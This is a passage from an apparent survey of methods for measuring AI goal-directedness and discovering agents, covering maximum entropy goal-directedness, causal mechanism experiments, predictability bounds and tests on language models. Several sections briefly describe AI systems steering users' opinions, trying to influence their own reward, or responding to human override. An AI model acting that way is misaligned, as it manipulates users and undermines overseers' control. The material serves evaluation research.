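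The mouse that does better on the right also scores 0.19 nats, although someone who knew its habits could predict it more accurately. When the tester specifies the utility function, MEG depends only on the expected utility that the system achieves, at least in the kind of environment for which MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms. It equals the least randomness that a policy must give up to achieve that utility. It is therefore close to Garrabrant's measure of optimisation, with random decisions as the default.

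### Scale, sign and influence

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change MEG, because the best β halves and the model policy stays the same. Adding a constant to them has no effect either. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers utilities from behaviour using similar model policies. If a tester gave it a known utility function and kept β at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities would raise this to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its behaviour was the same.

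Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change MEG either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. A developer, however, would want to know whether a model reliably protects its users' data or reliably leaks it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if the system does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later measure that is negative in this case and also adjusts for the model's capabilities.

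MEG is 0 for a system that chooses uniformly at random. Its maximum is the sum of log |D| over all decisions. A system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only best or only worst one. Because the score adds up over decisions, it works as an amount of evidence for the goal. The mouse with an 80% success rate provides 0.28 bits per decision, so 100 decisions provide 28 bits. Totals from tasks of different lengths therefore aren't directly comparable.

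A system scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy is uniform guessing, which predicts no better than the baseline. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They accept that MEG is 0 there, but point out that 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This seems harmless, since no behaviour there provides evidence of the goal. The mouse in the grid with the black hole also scores 0 for falling in, provided the utility depends only on where it ends up and not on how long it takes.

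### Means that look like ends

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that an agent is at least as goal-directed toward intermediate variables as toward a final outcome, whenever those variables contain all the information that the agent's decisions carry about the outcome. Suppose a woman posts a parcel so that it will reach her brother, and her decisions affect whether it arrives only through the posting. She is then at least as goal-directed toward posting the parcel as toward its arrival.

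The proof starts with any utility function for the parcel's arrival and defines a second one, which gives each possible state of the parcel this evening the expected utility of what follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so the model policies are the same. The best prediction based on posting is therefore at least as good as the best one based on arrival.

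MacDermott and colleagues call posting a "pseudo-terminal goal", because the woman's behaviour looks the same as if she valued it for its own sake. The theorem lets a tester look for evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term result. But it doesn't cover a means that the agent wants only in some circumstances. Someone who opens the window on hot days and shuts it on cold ones wants a comfortable room, and wants the window open only when it's hot. The theorem doesn't apply here because the weather affects both the decision and the room.

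### Calculating the score

The algorithms work in Markov decision processes, in which the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. If the tester knows the utility function, the steps are:

1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find the "soft" value of each action d in each state s, using Q_t(s,d) = E[U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_{t+1}(s′,d′))]. Here U_t is the utility at step t, and s′ and d′ are the next state and action.
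3. Construct the model policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ).
4. Compare the expected utilities of the system and the model policy. Raise β if the system does better, and lower it if the system does worse.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two are equal, then calculate the score.

For a large β, the logarithm in step 2 is close to the value of the best next action. Prediction quality has only one peak as β varies, so the procedure can't converge to a wrong answer. If the system is optimal, β keeps growing, but the score still approaches the right value.

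Sometimes the tester doesn't know the utility function. They may suspect, for instance, that a content recommender is steering its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. They can name those preferences as target variables and search for the utility function over them that gives the highest MEG. A neural network can represent the utility function. The algorithm adjusts the network along with β, raising the utility of states that the system reaches more often than the model policy does. The search may miss the best function, so the MEG it finds is only a lower bound.

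A tester can also replace the system's policy with a log of its behaviour and average over the trajectories. MacDermott and colleagues describe this estimate as unbiased, but the tester chooses β to fit the same log, so a random walker that happens to go right in three of its four moves will look slightly goal-directed. The best fit can never score below 0, so short logs of random behaviour score above 0 on average. Searching over many utility functions increases this bias.

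### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Its reward at each step is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended.

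In the first experiment, the agent usually made the best move but sometimes moved at random. The scores below are in nats, first for the true reward function and then for the best utility function a small neural network found.

| Share of random moves | True reward | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

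Both scores fall almost to 0, as they should, but the score for the true reward falls much of the way early on. Making a tenth of the moves random removes more than 90% of the 37.8 nats that an optimal policy scores. This is probably because a random move near the cliff lowers expected utility so much, and MEG for a known utility function reflects only expected utility. The neural network could learn a utility function that penalised falls less heavily. The slight rise at 90% may mean that the agent did slightly worse than random, which also increases MEG.

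In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the researchers extended the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal | True reward | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall in the middle column to the number of policies that do well. The easier a goal is to reach, the weaker the evidence from reaching it. They don't explain the small rise from three squares to four.

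The last column stays high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the agent's route better than the true reward did. The utility function with the highest score can therefore be narrower than the goal the system is optimising. With one goal square, the network scored below the true reward, which shows that the search can miss the highest-scoring utility function.

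### The corridor's scores

Suppose a walker's utility is the sum of its positions after each of its four moves. Going right is the single best move in every cell, even in cell 4, where going left would lower the total. A walker that always goes right scores the maximum, 4 × log₂ 2 = 4 bits. In the last two columns below, a coin flip before each run decides which end has the reward. The middle column uses a utility that increases the closer the walker is to the reward after each move. The last column uses whichever utility function of the positions, the reward's location and the instruction gives the highest score.

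| Walker | Further right is better (bits) | Nearer the reward is better (bits) | Best utility function (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Robot | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Planner | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Instructed walker | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Random walker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ball gets these scores only if the tester labels its direction as a decision with two options. Otherwise the ball has no decision variable and scores 0 throughout. MEG gives no guidance on which variables are decisions, whereas Kenton and colleagues try to discover them by experiment.

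The instructed walker scores 0 in the first column because it goes left in half its runs, which gives it the same expected utility as the random walker. It scores 4 bits when the utility function can reward following the instruction. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the target variables for any system that receives one. This would apply to a language model's prompt.

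The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. If the only goal is to finish in cell 4, the robot scores 2.68 bits. Only one of the 16 possible sequences of moves leads there from cell 0, but six do from cell 4, so finishing there is less impressive when the robot starts in cell 4. The 2.68 bits is also the robot's average optimisation power if the random walker provides the default distribution.

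### Choosing the variables

Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens always chooses the most probable next token. If the target variables include the model's text, a 100-token reply scores about 1,660 bits, even if it is gibberish. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

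Their solution is to leave the system's actions out of the target variables, whereas Orseau and colleagues penalise complicated goals. But leaving out the actions doesn't help if the other variables reveal them. In the corridor, two successive positions show which way a walker moved. If the utility function can depend on the whole path, a walker that always goes right, left, left, right scores 4 bits, the same as the planner.

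A tester can also miss the variable that matters. If the reward moves and the tester records only positions, the planner scores 0. Dividing a variable too coarsely or too finely can change the score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), an argument about human override of AI systems, assumes that an AI system is goal-directed in roughly this sense, but not that it is sentient or has human values. It points out that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some objective, not that the objective is the system's own.

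### New situations, access and cost

MEG covers only the situations a system actually encounters. If two mice would behave identically in any given room, but one starts in a maze with cheese and the other in an empty room, the first may score highly for seeking cheese while the second scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores.

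A goal may also predict behaviour well only because it happens to coincide with the real one. "Go right" and "go to the reward" both give the planner 4 bits while the reward stays at the right-hand end of the corridor, but moving the reward distinguishes the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under such interventions, but leave this to future work.

An observer who knows the right goal may still be unable to predict behaviour in a new situation, as in the example of the medical AI. According to Bellot and colleagues, the observer can rule out a choice only if some alternative has a higher expected utility in every model that fits the data. Ruling out a choice is more likely to be possible if the new condition was common in the old data, for example if many of the earlier patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces.

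To calculate MEG, the tester must also be able to run other policies in the same environment to find out how well the model policies would do, though they don't need an explicit causal model. For a recommender, this would mean showing partly random recommendations to real people or building a good simulation of them. The calculation may be impossible for large systems, because step 2 covers every action in every state. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, using a grid of only 40 squares.

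### Hidden states and unintended goals

MacDermott and colleagues hoped to extend MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as inputs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026) fitted a similar model to gpt-oss-20b, a language model that had to navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They calculated each state's value as a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations. They assumed the language model chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(value of the next state), and fitted the weights to its actual moves.

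On held-out data, the most probable move under these values matched the model's move 29.2% of the time when the model had to answer immediately and 45.2% of the time after it had reasoned. Random guessing among the four moves would match 25% of the time. The fitted values predict the model's behaviour better after reasoning, but they miss more than half of its moves. This doesn't show that the model has no goal, since the fitted values may describe that goal poorly.

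Information that an observer can read from a model's activations may also have little influence on what the model does. When Okcu and colleagues added a pattern associated with a particular move to the activations, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random pattern. By contrast, the model usually changed its preference when a sentence added to its reasoning said that its second choice was correct. A utility function based on hidden states could therefore predict decisions well without causing them.

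Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical about looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that too many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. Their result is weaker evidence against using activations, which show what a network is doing with a particular input, than against using weights.

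Another difficulty is that a capable system scores higher than a less capable one with the same goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b in grids of different sizes. A smaller share of the model's moves were optimal in grids that were larger or had more walls, even with the same instructions. A low MEG in the harder grids could therefore reflect a lack of skill.

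Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. A tester who scored the model only on reaching the goal square would see these moves as random errors. A utility function that also rewarded approaching the key would probably predict them better, so a search over utility functions might reveal an unintended attraction.

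### Groups as agents

The same predictive approach can apply to a group. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as an agent if describing its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. They note that anything counts as a rational agent if its utility is constant, because every action is then optimal. MEG avoids this problem because a constant utility predicts behaviour no better than random choice does, and so scores 0. Jørgensen and colleagues instead require a non-trivial agent's behaviour to change in some circumstances.

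The researchers simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to predict the resulting changes in each country's preferences. They then predicted pollution by treating each country as a single agent that responds rationally to the others. For comparison, they also predicted that pollution would stay the same.

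When each country used the median vote, treating countries as agents reduced the average error by 88.6%, from 1.248 to 0.142. With the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting system, the error fell by 95.0%. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% higher than if the researchers had predicted no change. A country run this way can switch from one citizen's preferences to another's at every vote, so a single set of preferences describes it poorly.

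## Finding agents by causal experiment

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a system actually meets. Kenton and colleagues focus on what the system would do if those situations changed. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent because it wouldn't adapt.

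The definition works even for a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision. Kenton and colleagues point out that the agent-or-device comparison works poorly for such systems, because their behaviour already has a very short description, and attributing a goal to them can't shorten it much.

### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. For the mouse on the ice, the graph is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's choice of left or right, X is the square it ends up in and U is whether it gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Picking up the mouse and putting it in the left square is an intervention on X. This can affect whether the mouse gets the cheese but not the choice it has already made, so the graph has an arrow from X to U and none from X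 to D.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks each variable as a decision, a utility or, if it is neither, a chance variable. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls a diagram with several agents a game graph and gives each agent its own colour. The paper explains that developers can use these diagrams to look for risks before they train a system. This only works if the diagram is accurate, which researchers often just assume.

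To check a diagram, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which sets how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for U is how often the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. Mechanisms can affect one another. If the chance of the cheese being on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that learns this will start going left. It will also switch if slipperier ice raises its chance of slipping from 25% to 75%. If both chances change, going right is best again.

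Physical mechanisms usually don't respond like this. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them.

An intervention on a mechanism has to last long enough for the system to learn about it. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice many times with the change in place, and recording its policy once the policy stops changing. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects only one run, so the mouse can't adapt to it. Flint's disturbances, such as overwriting a program's estimate, are of this kind. The difference matters because a system can't be expected to adapt to something it doesn't know about. For example, someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing is still an agent even if an engineer has secretly disconnected the button.

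### Three algorithms

Algorithm 1 uses experiments to draw a graph of all the variables, including the mechanisms:

1. Choose two variables, W and V, and hold all the others fixed.
2. Set W to different values. If the distribution of V changes, draw an arrow from W to V.
3. Repeat this for every ordered pair of variables and every setting of the others.
4. For each arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, make everything that W directly affects ignore W. Check that V's mechanism still responds to W's.
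5. Undo step 4, and make everything that V directly affects ignore V. Check that V's mechanism no longer responds to W's.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if it passes the checks in steps 4 and 5. Step 4 tests whether W matters to the system in itself or only through its effects. Step 5 tests whether V responds because of the effects V has.

In the mouse example, the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy is terminal. It passes step 4 because U doesn't affect anything else in the graph. It passes step 5 because the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese once the mouse's choice stops affecting where it ends up. The arrow from the iciness to the policy fails step 4 because the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice if getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position.

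Algorithm 2 turns the result into a game graph. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm therefore identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility, and treats the mouse's position as only a means to the cheese.

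Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction and needs no experiments. It takes a game graph, adds the mechanisms, and determines which of them could change the best rule for each decision. A researcher can use it to find out what experimental results a hand-drawn diagram implies.

Algorithm 1 can require a very large number of comparisons. The mouse example has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs. Even if each variable had only two values, finding the arrows could take 480 comparisons, and ten ordinary variables with their mechanisms could take about 100 million. Faster methods exist, but they usually need stronger assumptions. A tester could also reduce the number of comparisons by merging some of the variables. Kenton, the paper's first author, has no results on this but expects merging to preserve whether the algorithms find any agency, though not how many agents they find.

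### What the theorems assume

The main theorem says that Algorithms 1 and 2 recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism, and to one another.
3. An agent doesn't switch between equally good policies for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
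5. The tester can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Few animals or trained networks would meet the second assumption. The fourth assumption rules out false positives in advance, because under it anything that adapts for the sake of its effects is a decision. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms apply the definition correctly, but not that the definition is good.

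Two further theorems show when converting a graph to the other form and back gives the original. Under the same assumptions, this holds for a game graph converted to a mechanised graph with Algorithm 3 and back with Algorithm 2. It also holds for a mechanised graph converted to a game graph and back, if every mechanism that responds to another has at least one incoming terminal arrow. Without this condition, converting to a game graph loses some of the arrows between mechanisms.

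Algorithm 2 can find a decision under weaker conditions, though it may then label other variables as decisions too. The tester must include the agent's utility or something that leads to it, and the agent must care about it enough. The interventions must also change which policy is best, in a way the agent can learn about. A failure to adapt is therefore only weak evidence against agency. For example, if the chance of the cheese being on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the mouse should keep going right.

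### Correcting hand-drawn diagrams

Kenton and colleagues use their method to check several published or proposed diagrams, including one for a system that recommends content. Such a system might push its users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In their diagram, recommendations change the user's later opinions, but those opinions don't affect the predicted clicks, so the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

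However, developers commonly build such a model from data on past users. If people started reacting differently to what they were shown, the data would change, and so would the predictions and the recommendations. The mechanised graph therefore has a path that starts at how people's opinions react and ends at the system's policy, which suggests that the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different procedure for making the predictions, under which this path would not exist. The original diagram is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are a reliable guide to incentives only if no mechanism except a decision's responds to other mechanisms.

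Another case is actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI systems. One component, the critic, estimates the reward that each action would bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one reasonable-looking diagram treats only the critic as an agent. That diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. The algorithms find two agents. The critic's rule responds directly to changes in the effects of actions, while the actor's rule responds to them only through the critic. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic has one agent, which tries to influence both its surroundings and its reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this diagram accurate too, so the number of agents depends on the level of detail.

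They also correct a diagram by Langlois and Everitt of a system whose actions a human can override. The original diagram showed the policy as an ordinary variable, which suggested that the agent could see each override before acting. In the corrected version, the policy responds to how overriding works in general, but the agent doesn't observe individual overrides.

The algorithms fail in two of the paper's examples, both of which break the first assumption. One is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but has to infer them from what the human does. Because the robot and the human share a utility, the algorithms merge them into a single agent.

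In the other example, the algorithms miss an agent. Suppose a manager decides which kinds of work to praise. The praise affects only the worker's satisfaction. The manager cares only about which work gets done, and can influence that because the worker adapts to the manager's rule for praise. But Algorithm 1 holds the worker's rule fixed while testing the manager's, so the manager seems to have no reason to adapt, and the algorithms label the manager's decision as chance.

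### Moving the reward in the corridor

In the corridor, let D be a walker's move, X the cell it reaches and U whether it gets the reward. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the walker's rule for choosing moves, the effect of each move and the location of the reward. The tester moves the reward to the left end, keeps it there for many runs and compares each walker's rule before and after.

| Walker | Reward on the right | Reward on the left | Does the rule change? |
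|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Rolls right | Rolls right | No |
| Robot | Go right | Go right | No |
| Planner | Go right | Go left | Yes |
| Instructed walker | Go as instructed | Go as instructed | No |
| Random walker | Go either way | Go either way | No |

The planner is the only walker that changes its rule. Tilting the floor would turn the ball round, but this isn't adaptation, because the slope pushes the ball directly and doesn't change the consequences of the ball's movements.

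To count as an agent, the planner must also pass the check in step 5. Suppose the tester lifts it so that its wheels spin in the air, and gives it time to learn that its moves no longer do anything. If it was moving to get the reward, it now has no reason to respond when the reward switches to the other end of the corridor. A simpler machine, wired to turn its wheels toward the reward, would respond as before, so the algorithms would not count its move as a decision. The agent-or-device comparison could hardly distinguish the two machines in the corridor, because they behave identically while their wheels are on the floor.

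The instructed walker can go to either end, but its rule is always to walk the way it is told. The instruction is an ordinary variable that the walker observes, so a new instruction changes its moves but not its rule, and the algorithms therefore don't count it as an agent. They can still count something that follows instructions as an agent if it also adapts to changes in what its actions achieve. A courier, for example, is told where to go but will find another route if a road is closed.

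The result can change if the instruction comes from a person who wants the walker to reach the reward, rather than from a coin. The person changes the instruction when the reward moves, so the algorithms label the instruction as a decision. But if the tester leaves the instruction out of the graph, the walker's moves seem to respond to the reward, and the algorithms label those moves as the decision.

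Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. If the graph contains all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph omits the blueprint, or the utility if it omits correctness instead. Kenton and colleagues consider each label reasonable for the variables included.

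With some choices of variables, the tester would miss the walker entirely. For example, if the tester used five variables, each recording whether one of the cells was occupied, none of them would represent what the walker does.

### Disputes about mechanisms and utilities

In the appendix to their paper on MEG, MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that the same mouse example can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, with the same causal structure. The algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

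The corridor has this problem if a coin flip before each run decides which end has the reward. If the tester treats the reward's location as something the planner observes, the planner follows the same rule in every run, "go to the reward", and looks no more like an agent than the instructed walker. To see the planner adapt, the tester would have to change something else, perhaps by reversing the planner's motors so that trying to go left takes it right.

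Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer for situations that repeat. In their example, a program chooses between slot machines. The odds affect what it wins on the first play, and the win affects how it chooses on the second. If the tester leaves the first play out of the graph, an arrow runs directly from the odds to the program's rule for choosing. The mechanisms are then whatever stays the same from one play to the next. But the tester still has to decide what counts as one play. In chess it could be a move or a whole game. The approach also assumes that a system adapts only between plays, whereas a person may change their whole plan after a single surprise.

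The second objection is that the algorithms can only find a utility that is already among the variables. If the mouse's graph left out the cheese, the algorithms would label the mouse's position as its utility. In MEG, by contrast, the tester adds a hypothesised utility to the model.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so a system that adapts very slightly gets the same label as one that adapts to everything. They also object that the method is theoretical. In a post about agency from a causal perspective, they suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it then performs, how many changes in its environment it can cope with and how many different goals it can take on. As an example of differences in speed, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take thousands of years to grow thicker fur. These measures would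 fit the definition well, but they would need even more experiments.

### Training processes and frozen policies

Most AI systems learn during training and then keep the same weights. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by trial and error is generally not an agent after training, because it won't change if its actions start to have different effects. The policy together with its training process is an agent, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They likewise count the thermostat as an agent only when its designers are included.

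The part that adapts is therefore the training algorithm, often a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. It seems odd to call this an agent, or even the main part of one. Evolution would also count as an agent, because it would have given animals different reflexes in a different world. Kenton and colleagues accept such results and consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

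The conclusion about frozen policies is less convincing for systems that can learn without changing their weights. Suppose a network was trained only with cheese on the left and learned to go left. If it keeps going left after the cheese moves, it clearly hasn't adapted. But a language model playing a computer game might detect that gravity had become weaker, infer the consequences and change how it jumps. It would then have adapted to a change in what its actions do, even though its weights are fixed.

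Whether the definition counts this model as an agent depends on what the tester calls its policy. The policy changes if it means how the model plays after learning about the new gravity, but not if it means the complete mapping from everything the model has read to what it does next. The first meaning seems better for a developer, who wants to know how a model will respond to new circumstances after release, when nobody may be retraining it.

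### Finding boundaries without experiments

Kenton and colleagues assume that the tester already has a suitable list of variables. Unsupervised agent discovery tries to find agents in unlabelled data, without interventions, by looking for Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. An agent's blanket would consist of its senses and its actions.

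One experiment with this approach simulated several simple controllers in a shared environment. The program removed variables that hardly changed and grouped the rest according to how much information they shared. It then tested whether each group had a blanket, allowing a small leak of information. If the test failed, the program tried again with fewer groups.

The program quickly merged controllers that interacted or shared resources, because they no longer had separate blankets. It would also merge separate systems that always did the same thing, such as solar panels responding to the same sunlight. Without a lot of data, it tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed.

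These errors are a serious problem for finding agents, since most agents interact with others. The method also tests for the wrong property, because a blanket shows only that a system has a boundary, and a sealed box of gas has one too. Finding boundaries might still help a tester choose variables for causal experiments, which could then show whether anything inside a boundary adapts.

### Predicting choices in new situations

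An observer who can't experiment may still predict some of an agent's choices from a log of its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues calculate how far this is possible under strong assumptions. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and always makes the choice with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each choice are correct in the environment where the observer watched it. The log must include every possible choice and the utility that followed.

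They call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one choice, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two choices, the definitions are equivalent.

In their example of the medical AI, 40% of patients already have the blood pressure that the new drug produces. For these patients, the AI's first treatment, A, works half the time, and its second, B, always works. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for B, it would fail for all of them and A would work for all of them. B's expected utility would then be 0.4, against 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for A, so B's advantage would be −0.4. In the best case for B, it would work for all of them and A would fail for all of them, which gives B 1.0 against 0.2, an advantage of 0.8. Since B's advantage could be negative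 or positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Now suppose that 80% of patients already had this blood pressure and responded to the treatments in the same way. Even in the worst case, B would have an expected utility of 0.8, against 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for A, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. In this example, the AI becomes predictable once more than two-thirds of patients have this blood pressure.

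Bellot and colleagues also relax some of their assumptions and consider other kinds of change. The figures below are lower limits on each treatment's advantage over the other. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's limit is above 0. A limit of −1 gives no information.

| Situation | Limit for B over A | Limit for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| AI's beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
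| AI has its own measure of health, which agrees with at least 90% of observed recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New population in which 90% have this blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| AI knows that something has changed, but not how | −1 | −1 |

The last row applies regardless of what the log contains. Seeing the AI act in several environments can narrow the limits, especially if some of those environments already include part of the new change. Knowing about the causal structure can also help, for example if the observer knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery.

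An observer cannot learn some of an AI's beliefs from a log of its behaviour, however long the log is. Bellot and colleagues prove that any log is compatible with the AI believing that a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair in this sense.

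The limits also depend on the system optimising a utility. If it has only learned a habit, it may keep making a choice that the observer has ruled out. Before relying on such a prediction, an observer should therefore check that the system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

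## Tests of goal-directedness on language models

Anyone testing a language model for goals must first decide what counts as the system. It could be the trained network alone, the network with a particular prompt, or the network running in a loop with tools and a memory. Developers call the program around the network a scaffold or harness.

Some of what looks like agency may come from the scaffold. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an agent whose scaffold stores the plans it has committed to. When the experimenters removed only this store, the agent abandoned its plan at almost every step. A test of the model alone would therefore find hardly any of the persistence that a test of the whole agent would find. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports a separate result for each combination of model and harness, which seems the safest practice.

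The tester also has to choose what counts as an action and what counts as an outcome. Treating each word as an action would reveal little, as MacDermott and colleagues warn in the case of MEG. For a model that uses tools, it is better to treat commands as actions and their effects on files or websites as outcomes. The empowerment estimates for web-browsing models also relied on commands and their effects.

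Finally, the tester can treat the instruction as part of the system or part of its surroundings, as with the instructed walker. If it is part of the system, a model told to book a flight and the same model told to cancel one are two systems with opposite goals. If it is part of the surroundings, there is one system, and the tester measures how well it pursues whatever goal it receives. The second choice makes models easier to compare, but the tester learns little about which goals they would pursue without being told.

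### How much of its ability a model uses

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, treats the instruction as part of the surroundings and tests networks without scaffolds. It defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the average performance of random choices, and R_c is the best average performance possible with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of what it can do, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse.

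Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two random blocks give 15 cm on average, and the two tallest give 17.5 cm. One model measures blocks poorly and could average at most 16.5 cm, while another could average at most 17 cm. If both average 16.5 cm, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.75. MEG would give them the same score, because it depends only on how well they do.

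The researchers used four tasks with three, four or five such blocks, and tested the abilities that each task requires separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Use known heights to divide the blocks into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
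| Plan and execute | Divide the blocks in the same way, but also build the towers | Those for cognitive effort, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All of the above |

Each measurement of a block's height has a typical error of 10%, but the model can take any number of measurements. When the model builds the two towers, the environment replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its own replies.

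For information gathering, the researchers estimated R_c as follows:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and record its error. Repeat this many times.
2. Take a set of blocks from the main task, and add one of the recorded errors to each true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the true height of their tower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and average the results.

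The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly in tasks that required measuring. The paper shows the scores only as bar charts, but a LessWrong post on it, *GDM paper*, gives scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4.

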